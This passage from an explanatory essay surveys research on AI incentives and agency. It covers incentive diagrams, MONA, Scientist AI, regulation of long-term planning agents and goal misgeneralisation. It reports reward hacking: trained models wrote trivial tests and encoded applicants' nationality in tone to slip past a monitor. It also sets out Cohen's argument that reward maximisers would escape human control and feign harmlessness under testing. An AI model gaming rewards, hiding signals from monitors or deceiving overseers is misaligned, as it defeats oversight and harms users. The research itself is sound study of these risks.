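Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by changing the objective. The developer rewards the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, rather than for actual clicks. The user's later opinions then have no arrow to the utility, so they no longer lie on a path from the decision to the utility. The system still has an incentive to obtain predicted clicks, which should keep its recommendations useful.

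Kenton and colleagues found that this conclusion depends on how the developer fits the click model, which the diagram doesn't show. Suppose the developer fits it to records of past users who saw whole batches of posts. The users who saw political posts had hardened opinions by the time they clicked, so the model predicts 60 percent for political posts, and the recommender learns to show them. If political posts had not changed past users' opinions, the model would have predicted 30 percent, and the recommender would have learned to show apolitical posts.

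The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts change people's opinions. With mechanism variables added, the dependence appears as

$$\tilde{H}_2 \to \tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$$

where $\tilde{H}_2$ determines how posts change a user's opinions, $\tilde{U}$ is the fitted click model and $\tilde{D}$ is the recommender's policy.

Once the click model is fixed, the system gains nothing by hardening a particular user's opinions, so the path criterion is mathematically correct here. But the system will harden them anyway, because hardening produced clicks in the records. The set-up would therefore pass the test and still manipulate users, even if its designers wanted to prevent manipulation.

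The developer can avoid this by fitting the model to posts that users saw one at a time. The model then predicts 30 percent for political posts no matter how strongly a batch of them would affect opinions, and the arrow from $\tilde{H}_2$ to $\tilde{U}$ disappears. Everitt and colleagues had suggested this, warning that the model must predict what the original user would click. Kenton and colleagues object that the same diagram describes both click models, although only one of them is safe.

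They conclude that an incentive analysis is trustworthy only if the mechanisms of non-decision variables have no incoming arrows. In practice, the developer has to find out what influenced the data that each fitted component of the set-up was fitted to.

This matters for language models, because developers often train them with a fitted objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, the developer fits a reward model to their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) represents a common failure of this method with a causal graph:

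$$\text{response} \to \text{surface features} \to \text{estimated rating} \leftarrow \text{hidden preferences} \to \text{true preference}$$

The surface features include length, bullet points and a confident tone. If we treat the estimated rating as the utility, the path criterion implies an incentive to influence these features but not the true preference. The graph exaggerates the problem because it omits the path through the quality of the response, and people do prefer better answers. It still predicts the padded, confident style that such training tends to produce.

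The reward model also fails Kenton and colleagues' condition. If raters stopped trusting a confident tone, the developer would fit a different reward model and the language model would learn a different style. The raters' habits therefore help determine the policy. The language model can learn to exploit the raters' weaknesses even if the diagram contains no path from the response to the raters.

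### An actor and a critic

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the method in 2019 with the example of an actor-critic system, in which the actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. The action $A$ determines the next state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. If $Q$ is the critic's list of estimates, its estimate for the chosen action is $Y = Q(A)$. The critic learns to minimise its error, so its utility is

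$$W = -(R - Y)^2$$

The system is meant to obtain reward by influencing the state, but the criterion misses this if we treat only $Q$ as a decision and the action as a chance event. That treatment seems reasonable, since the actor just follows the critic's output. However, the only directed path from the decision to the utility is then $Q \to Y \to W$. Neither the state nor the reward lies on this path, so under the criterion there is no incentive to influence either of them.

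Suppose going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0. The critic learns the estimates (1, 0) and the actor goes left. If the effects of the two actions are swapped during training, the critic learns (0, 1) and the actor goes right. The system adapts to the effects of its actions in two stages, but the mistaken diagram includes only one of them as a decision. The arrows between mechanisms show both stages. As before, an arrow is terminal if it shows something a decision maker pursues for its own sake.

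| Arrow between mechanisms | Present? | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|
| How actions change the state → critic's policy | Yes | No |
| How actions change the state → actor's policy | No | – |
| Critic's policy → actor's policy | Yes | No |
| How $W$ measures the critic's error → critic's policy | Yes | Yes |
| How $Y$ depends on advice and action → actor's policy | Yes | Yes |

The actor responds to a change in what its actions do only because the critic's estimates change. If someone fixes those estimates, the actor doesn't respond. The terminal arrows identify two decisions with different utilities, so Christiano's diagram is wrong to treat the actor's choice as a chance variable.

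The path criterion covers a single decision, so it still can't be applied to the corrected diagram, which has two decision makers. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need a new concept of incentive to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic. In the meantime, a developer can use a less detailed diagram in which the whole system makes one decision, $A$, and receives the reward as its utility. The path is then $A \to S \to R$, and the criterion correctly finds an incentive to influence the state.

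A reasonable precaution is to draw the diagram at more than one level of detail and to be suspicious if an incentive disappears when one learning component is redrawn as a chance event. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, commented on Kenton and colleagues' summary that their definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it in practice. In a separate exchange about how much computation such graphs require, Everitt wrote that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts and that it hardly matters whether practical discovery algorithms exist. That seems fair for the theory, but someone who relies on a diagram to approve a training run needs the diagram to be correct.

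### When the learning algorithm reveals an incentive

Both the original and the corrected diagrams describe an objective, but whether a system exploits an incentive also depends on how it learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with small learning systems. The paper calls an incentive present if exploiting it would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to exploit it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does exploit it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

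In one of their tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but reduces the next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues designed the learner to be myopic, optimising only its current reward, so it should always defect. They counted cooperation as a failure because it showed that the learner was giving up current reward for future reward.

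An ordinary myopic learning algorithm almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward was the same. Learners that had cooperated earlier were in a better position when population-based training compared them, so it kept and copied them.

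A diagram can represent this if the developer draws the outer algorithm as well as the inner learner. Each learner's objective contains only its current reward, but the outer algorithm's comparison includes rewards that depend on earlier moves. This adds a path from a move through the next state to a later reward, which a diagram of the inner learner alone would omit.

Another result is harder to represent in the diagram. Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience, also failed in three of five runs without any outer algorithm, by cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly experienced defecting after it had defected and cooperating after it had cooperated. This made cooperation look about as good as defection. The diagram correctly shows that a myopic learner gains nothing from cooperating, but this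 learner wasn't optimal, so a missing path doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both its users' interests and who kept using it. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate and changed its users faster. The researchers tried to hide the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions went to another. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The experiments are small and old, and the recommender's influence on its users was built into the simulation, but they still show that a developer has to analyse the training algorithm as well as the reward.

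### Removing paths to later rewards

A more direct test is to change the paths in a training design and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this in *MONA* for reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later.

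In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action $a_i$ affects the resulting state $s_i$, which affects later states and all their rewards:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

By the path criterion, the system has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), instead trains each action only on

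$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer looks ahead, but the optimisation doesn't. Later rewards are no longer utilities for this action, so Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and approval, for example by misleading the overseer about a single action.

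The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two of these used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash (an older Google model), and in those two both methods received the same feedback.

In the programming environment, the model wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA got less reward during training than the ordinary one but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

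In the loan environment, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues made the correct answer match nationality every time and cash flow only 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that used only cash flow could average $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and almost never triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality,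 and the same change made little difference to it.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid in which a system earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the system is meant to push in only one. But the system can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so the system benefits from it only through later rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from Farquhar and colleagues' released data.

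| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Two further experiments in this environment suggest that the incentive caused the difference. To test whether MONA had worked only because the system never tried blocking the camera, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always hacked, and MONA removed the behaviour. They also varied how many future steps the training optimised over. Hacking became more common as this horizon grew, but the horizon could be longer without hacking when blocking the camera took more boxes.

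The prediction also held in a variant of the loan experiment that put a path back. To set the approval for a summary, the researchers let a frozen model make the loan decision and recorded the result. The approval then depended on what happened after the summary, and the model being trained again learned to convey nationality through its tone. This is a warning to developers, because checking outcomes seems a natural way to improve an overseer's judgement.

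Farquhar and colleagues designed these environments to contain tempting hacks, so the results don't show how often an incentive leads to hacking elsewhere. The incentive didn't lead to hacking in an auction environment that they left out of the main results. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each valued the item more in exactly half of them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the models could have taken turns to win at very low prices. They tried this during training, sometimes signalling their limits through their opening bids, but settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues think problems with the learning set-up were probably responsible. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present, but the models didn't end up pursuing it.

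Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies is already close to MONA. MONA would make a bigger difference to the training of systems that developers reward for the final outcome of long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, partly because a system trained with it is unlikely to learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand.

It also depends on a good overseer. The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. The best of these runs had no hacking, but the system did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. As Heath acknowledges, a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so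 they are weak evidence of what longer training would produce.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee that the behaviour won't occur. A myopic system may block a camera by accident, for instance because the blocking move also earns immediate reward, and then find the rest of the hack within its short horizon. They also note that if developers give a model a lasting character, the model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. A diagram of the rewards would not show a path to these hacks.

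## Classifying a system by its design and training method

An incentive diagram doesn't establish whether training will produce an agent. To try to answer that question, some researchers group systems by training method, objective and resources, all of which developers know before training starts. They then argue about the agency of each group as a whole.

### Definition first or training first

In 2021, Ngo and Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about where work on goal-directedness should begin. Shimi, who had just reviewed the existing definitions with collaborators, wanted to first define goal-directedness in a way that researchers could check in a given system, then study how training produces it. Ngo preferred definitions that let people predict a system's behaviour from how developers train it, before they have observed the system.

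Ngo gave three reasons for classifying a system by its design and training method. Nobody had built the very advanced systems that people were worried about, so any estimate of how likely they were to be goal-directed had to consider how goal-directedness would arise. A deceptive system might behave well while people watched it, so observing its behaviour wasn't enough. And anyone who built a dangerous system would need to know which part of the training had made it dangerous.

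Shimi agreed with the third reason but thought that a definition people could check by looking inside a system would also help with deception. Another argument for Shimi's position is that someone who defines goal-directedness as whatever reinforcement learning produces can never discover that reinforcement learning sometimes fails to produce it.

Ngo thought researchers should move back and forth between a tentative definition and examples of systems that someone could build, but doubted that agency has a formal definition any more than tables or democracy do. On this view, agency is a loose cluster of traits, and researchers should find the traits that add a lot to the danger and little to the capabilities, then design training that keeps them out. Shimi accepted this plan but thought that nobody yet understood the traits well enough to design such training.

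If Ngo is right, no theorem will identify every agent and exclude everything else. A practical test could still work, since people recognise most tables without a theory of what a table is.

### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a legal classification of AI systems by design. They want governments to stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to control the resources needed to build them. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. On the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024, Michael Cohen gave reinforcement learning over long horizons as the central example.

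Their argument starts from a system whose objective is to maximise its reward. If people may withhold the reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it can. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, because giving a capable system a real opportunity to escape is dangerous, and a system that recognises a fake opportunity will pretend to be harmless. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be benign, even "magnificent", but says that nobody knows how to make one.

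To apply the definition, Cohen would list the capabilities that would let a system escape human control, then estimate what resources and training method could produce them. Regulators would permit any system that used too little computation to be dangerous. They would forbid a system designed to pursue long-term goals competently unless they could rule out the dangerous capabilities. Cohen mentioned only a rough limit of 10 to the "20 something" operations, or perhaps 10 to the "30 something".

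Systems that purely imitate humans would be exempt. An imitator may need more intelligence than the people it imitates, because predicting the next word of a newspaper article from 1946 requires knowing a lot about that year. But the article it produces will advance a goal about as well as a human journalist's would. Cohen concedes that someone might retrain an imitator towards another objective and bring out abilities it doesn't show when imitating people.

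The definition also leaves out some reinforcement learners. Cohen has designed one that works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward within the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so affecting the outside world cannot increase the system's reward, even if it can model that world well. Such a system would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

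Chatbots are harder to classify. Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners if they have had any training on human feedback, but capable mainly because they imitate human text. The definition doesn't specify how much reinforcement learning turns an imitator into a long-term planning agent. Cohen expects false positives and thinks society should accept them until researchers can draw a tighter boundary. That may be a sensible precaution, but it means nobody knows the test's error rate.

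### Objections to sorting by method and compute

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that training compute is the only specific criterion that Cohen and colleagues suggest for deciding which of these agents are dangerous. Compute does have one great advantage as a before-training test, which is that a developer can work it out from the plan. A common rule of thumb for a language model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text is

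$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives $6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}$.

Osogami objects that much of an agent's ability to reason comes from computation after training, such as searching through many possible plans. Training and use are also hard to separate in agents that keep learning while they work. Osogami would instead limit how many actions in a row a system may take on its own, however its developers made it. If experience shows that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow $T$. This rule covers how a system operates, so it can't classify a training design. It also depends on what counts as one action, since an agent can, in one step, write a program that does a thousand things when it runs.

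A deeper objection is that the training method stops being evidence about goal-directedness once a system is capable enough. Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that reinforcement learning is designed to encourage goal-directedness, but that any highly capable system must contain some goal-directedness anyway. For example, if only systems that pursue goals can run a company for a year, then a system that can do this must pursue goals, however it was trained.

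*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives a reason to believe this. Long tasks in the real world involve unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched targets at each obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to its target. "Wanting" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. If the argument is right, Cohen's exemption for imitators is safe only if they are no better at long tasks than the people they imitate.

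One reply is that "goal-directed" can mean either pursuing one fixed goal in every context or being able to pursue many goals and adopting whichever one the context supplies. High capability seems to imply only the second, which is less obviously dangerous. Gillen partly agrees but calls the second condition unstable. Under this distinction, the training method may still matter, because equally capable systems could differ in whether they have a goal of their own.

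The phrase "designed to produce plans" is also ambiguous. Developers can apply the definition before training if the phrase refers to their intention, but not if it refers to what the network does. AlphaStar's developers, for example, know how they trained it to play the strategy game StarCraft. Yet *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) leaves open whether AlphaStar does anything close to representing long-term consequences and acting on them, though it grants that the program executes complex strategies over long periods.

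### Scientist AI

Developers can also use classification by design to build systems that aren't agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without acting to change it. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks the actions an AI agent proposes. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing it.

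In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base the system's design on an account of agency with three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and act accordingly. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three. The Scientist AI is supposed to have high intelligence, restricted affordances and very little goal-directedness.

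Their example of a preference is a classifier whose designers give double weight to one class. Suppose a message is spam with probability $p$ and the classifier reports $q$. With the ordinary objective, its expected score is

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest when $q = p$. If the designers double the first term, the best report becomes $q = 2p/(1+p)$, so a message that is equally likely to be spam or not gets a report of 0.67. A developer can find this kind of preference by reading the objective. It is a very slight one, and hardly anyone would call an over-cautious spam filter an agent.

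Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, please or deceive, so they may pick up human drives along with facts. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record who said what and when, which Fornasiere and colleagues call contextualization. For example, a thousand web pages asserting that the Earth is flat would become a thousand records of someone asserting it, and the system would learn about those people rather than about the Earth.

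The other main feature is consequence invariance, which means that no training update may depend on what the system's predictions cause in the world. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. It also rules out less obvious practices, such as keeping whichever version of a system customers like best. That would select predictors by their effects, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

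Predictions that influence what they predict pose a special difficulty. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing keeps depositors calm, and the chance is then 5 percent, but a forecast of 90 percent starts a run that raises the chance to 90 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system trained on the results could learn to choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead train it on hypothetical questions of the form "if you answered $q$, how likely would the event be?", though they say getting accurate answers to these is an open problem.

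When several forecasts would be accurate, one suggestion is to choose blindly, for example by taking the one that commits least about the future. In the bank example, 90 percent is the less certain forecast, so this rule could ruin the bank. A system can therefore do harm without having any goal, which is one reason the design also includes a guardrail. The 2025 proposal also allowed for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI has no influence, and a critic pointed out that these will be less accurate in a world where people act on them.

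### The formal safety argument

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor $Q(y \mid x)$ estimates the probability of a statement $y$ in a context $x$. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n(y \mid x)$, the probability an ideal reasoner would assign to $y$ in that context after combining a fixed prior with the $n$ contextualised records.

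The same predictor also acts as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code has it estimate the probability of a harm $H$ with and without the answer. The code withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{Q(H \mid \text{answer})}{1-Q(H \mid \text{answer})} - \ln\frac{Q(H \mid \text{no answer})}{1-Q(H \mid \text{no answer})} > \alpha$$

If answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01, the difference is about 2.3, so a threshold of $\alpha = 2$ would block the answer.

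A predictor could cause serious harm through this guardrail only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among all possible predictors, and that consequence-invariant training does not favour them. They prove that, under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce one.

As a simplified illustration of the argument, suppose a harmful plan needs errors in a particular direction on 100 questions, and a random predictor makes each error independently with probability one half. It makes all 100 errors with probability $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Even if training accidentally made such predictors a million times more likely, their probability would stay below $10^{-24}$.

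The argument is weakest on whether the errors are independent, because neural networks reuse what they learn. A single mistaken generalisation, such as "AI systems rarely cause harm", could produce all 100 errors at once. The theorem allows for this kind of accidental concentration, but the size of its bound depends on how rare dangerous predictors are assumed to be. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that they are rare, but a developer would need to estimate how rare they are for a particular network before relying on the result.

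The result covers only hidden goals in the predictor, and excludes misuse and honest mistakes due to too little data or computation. It measures safety by what $P_n$ recognises as harmful, which may not include every real hazard. The paper also specifies what contextualization must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it. Still, this is a rare attempt to bound in advance the probability that a training design will produce a dangerous hidden goal.

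### Turning a predictor into an agent

A few lines of code can turn a good predictor into a planner. Given a goal $G$, the code asks for the probability of $G$ after each available plan and carries out the best one:

$$a^* \in \arg\max_a \; Q(G \mid x, a)$$

In the corridor, this loop would choose the same moves as the cart that plans with a map. The predictor has no goal, but together with the loop it searches for plans that score well on an explicit objective, so the combined system is an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

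Bengio and colleagues accept that people can use the predictor as part of an agent. They would put any agency into separate code that people can inspect, and let the predictor veto that code's actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the code proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. This arrangement makes the goal easier to find. But a classification by training method then applies only to the predictor, and anyone who adds a loop can change the classification of the whole system without further training.

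The predictor can also supply agency indirectly, because it has to model agents to predict them. A user could ask what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make a drug, and follow the answer. To prevent this, Fornasiere and colleagues would bar public users from asking about the behaviour of agents and use another copy of the system to filter out harmful questions.

The argument that success at long tasks involves wanting seems weaker for the predictor alone, because the predictor never has to carry out a plan and recover from surprises. The argument applies more clearly to the predictor and the loop together, since nothing would keep pursuing the target if the loop stopped.

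*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a different objection, that no amount of correlational data can establish what causes what. A system also needs causal assumptions or the ability to act, and reinforcement learning provides the ability to act. This is right about purely passive observations, but scientific papers also report the results of interventions, and a system can learn from experiments that other people performed. Whether the written record contains enough of these experiments is an empirical question.

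### Checklists for finished systems

Checklists classify a system by what it does, usually after someone has built it. The checklist in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) covers five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Lassiter and Bent note that leading companies define agents differently. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own processes and use of tools.

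Lassiter and Bent collect measurements for each dimension, whereas the AI Agent Index mostly applies thresholds for inclusion. One measure of navigation scores a successful run as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and a failed run as zero. A cart that reaches the dock in four moves when two would do scores 0.5. A measure of tool use adds one point each time the agent uses a tool in the best way, subtracts one for each misuse and half a point each time the agent ignores a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that uses a tool in the best way seven times, misuses one once and ignores a better one twice in ten opportunities scores 0.5.

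Both scores are easy to repeat, but they measure competence at least as much as agency, and someone has to run the system to get them. One item in the compendium does concern design. It is the long-standing distinction between deliberative agents, which reason with an internal model of their environment, and reactive agents, which follow condition-action rules. As with the torpedo's feedback loop, an engineer can tell from the design which kind a system will be only if someone built the model or rules by hand.

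### What the law defines

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". It sets no minimum level, so it doesn't separate agents from other AI systems. For general-purpose models, the act uses training compute instead. Under a provision quoted by Osogami, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and its provider then has obligations such as technical documentation. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, so the classification can take effect before training ends.

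In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, also relied on training compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to addressing agency. According to the Center for AI Policy's podcast, the harms it covered included serious crimes that an AI system commits autonomously. But a developer can't tell from a system's training design whether it will cause such harm.

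Compute thresholds can apply early because they don't depend on most of the design. A Scientist AI and a reinforcement learner trained on year-long tasks would fall under the same European presumption if each were a general-purpose model that took $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. Cohen and colleagues' proposal is aimed only at the reinforcement learner.

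## Whether a training design predicts the goals of the trained system

A test applied before training can work only if the training design carries information about the system it will produce. But a design may show that the system is likely to pursue some goal without showing which one.

### When training should favour search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe the conditions under which they expected training to produce an optimiser, a system that searches internally for options that score well on its own objective. Their main argument is that search becomes more useful as the environment becomes more varied. Training can either tune a network's reactions in advance or produce a network that works out what to do in each new situation. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a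 network gains nothing by searching. In a more varied environment, training has to spread its tuning over many situations, while a single search procedure can help in all of them.

Their toy model has $N$ situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimisation power and spends $f(x)$ of them on building a network that can contribute $x$ bits by searching. It divides the rest among the $N$ situations. Training should then favour the $x$ that maximises

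$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$.

| Situations | Bits from tuning, per situation | Bits from search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

With ten situations, the best network consists almost entirely of tuned reactions, and with a thousand it uses only search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions, such as that a search procedure is equally hard to build however varied the environment is.

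They also discuss other features of a design.

| Feature of the design | Expected effect on learned search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards simple networks | Encourages it | A search procedure can be shorter than a list of the actions it finds |
| Large network with memory | Encourages it | The network has more room and time to compute |
| People in the environment or data | Encourages it | A system that models how people plan could reuse that ability |
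| Penalty on running time | Discourages it | Tuned reactions are faster |
| Hand-written search | Discourages it | The network has less left to work out |
| Separate table entry for every input | Prevents it | A table can't search |

A developer can check all of these before training. It is harder to tell whether training can reach a search procedure through small steps that each improve performance, since an incomplete one may be useless. The list also has no thresholds or error rates, so it gives reasons to expect search in a system but isn't yet a practical test.

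### Planning in small networks

The best evidence for these conditions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A network called DRC learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, which means nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure. It trained on a wide variety of levels, has a memory, and applies the same parameters to every square, which favours compact solutions. By Hubinger and colleagues' conditions, it was a good candidate for learned search.

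In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to decode the network's plans from its internal activations. For each square, a classifier predicted in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Together these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting.

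In levels with a short and a long route, Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan by altering the activations in the network's last layer to represent the long route. The agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of attempts, respectively, so the plans influence what the agent does. The plans emerged during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

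Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the network's procedure from its parameters. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts back those that run into obstacles. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimisers with goals exist. This seems right on a loose reading of "explicitly represented objective". The reading has to be loose because the network compares paths by how strongly it activates them and doesn't calculate a separate score for each plan.

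These results support the prediction that varied, branching tasks favour search, but they conflict with some of its details. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, yet DRC dates from that year. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without memory, so planning doesn't require memory.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that a network that played chess well without hand-written search would have to learn something like a search of its own. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jenner and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this work to longer sequences. Leela's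 network normally guides a hand-written search, so a network can learn to look ahead even when it is paired with one.

All of these networks play games with fixed rules. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

Even a training design that reliably produces planning may not determine the objective of that planning. The Sokoban reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no per-step cost in the activations that determine which path the network takes. The network usually takes short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

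*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example of a larger mismatch. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used many levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the intended goal. An incentive diagram would correctly have shown an incentive to reach the coin.

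The layout made "get the coin" and "go right" equally successful in training, as happened with the cart and the dock. A developer can look for such coincidences in a design and remove them. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

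It is harder to predict which goal an agent will learn when two features of its target always appear together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of the runs they counted, although the training reward did not favour colour over shape.

Hubinger and colleagues had given reasons to expect substitute goals, which can be simpler to represent than the real objective and save the system from working out how its actions affect that objective. A child who dislikes pain, for example, needn't calculate how a stubbed toe would affect its chances of reproducing. A penalty on running time might therefore make search less likely to arise, but make the wrong goal more likely if it does.

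The CoinRun agent may not have had a single goal. It was an actor-critic system, and its critic gave the highest value to standing next to the wall at the end of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor ran straight through every one of the 114 times it reached the wall.

None of this shows that the agent was planning, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimisation. They applied Orseau and colleagues' measure to example paths in a simple grid. A path that led competently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck. But they didn't calculate this for CoinRun, where "run right and jump over obstacles" might describe the behaviour as well as a goal would.

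### Predicting preferences from training history

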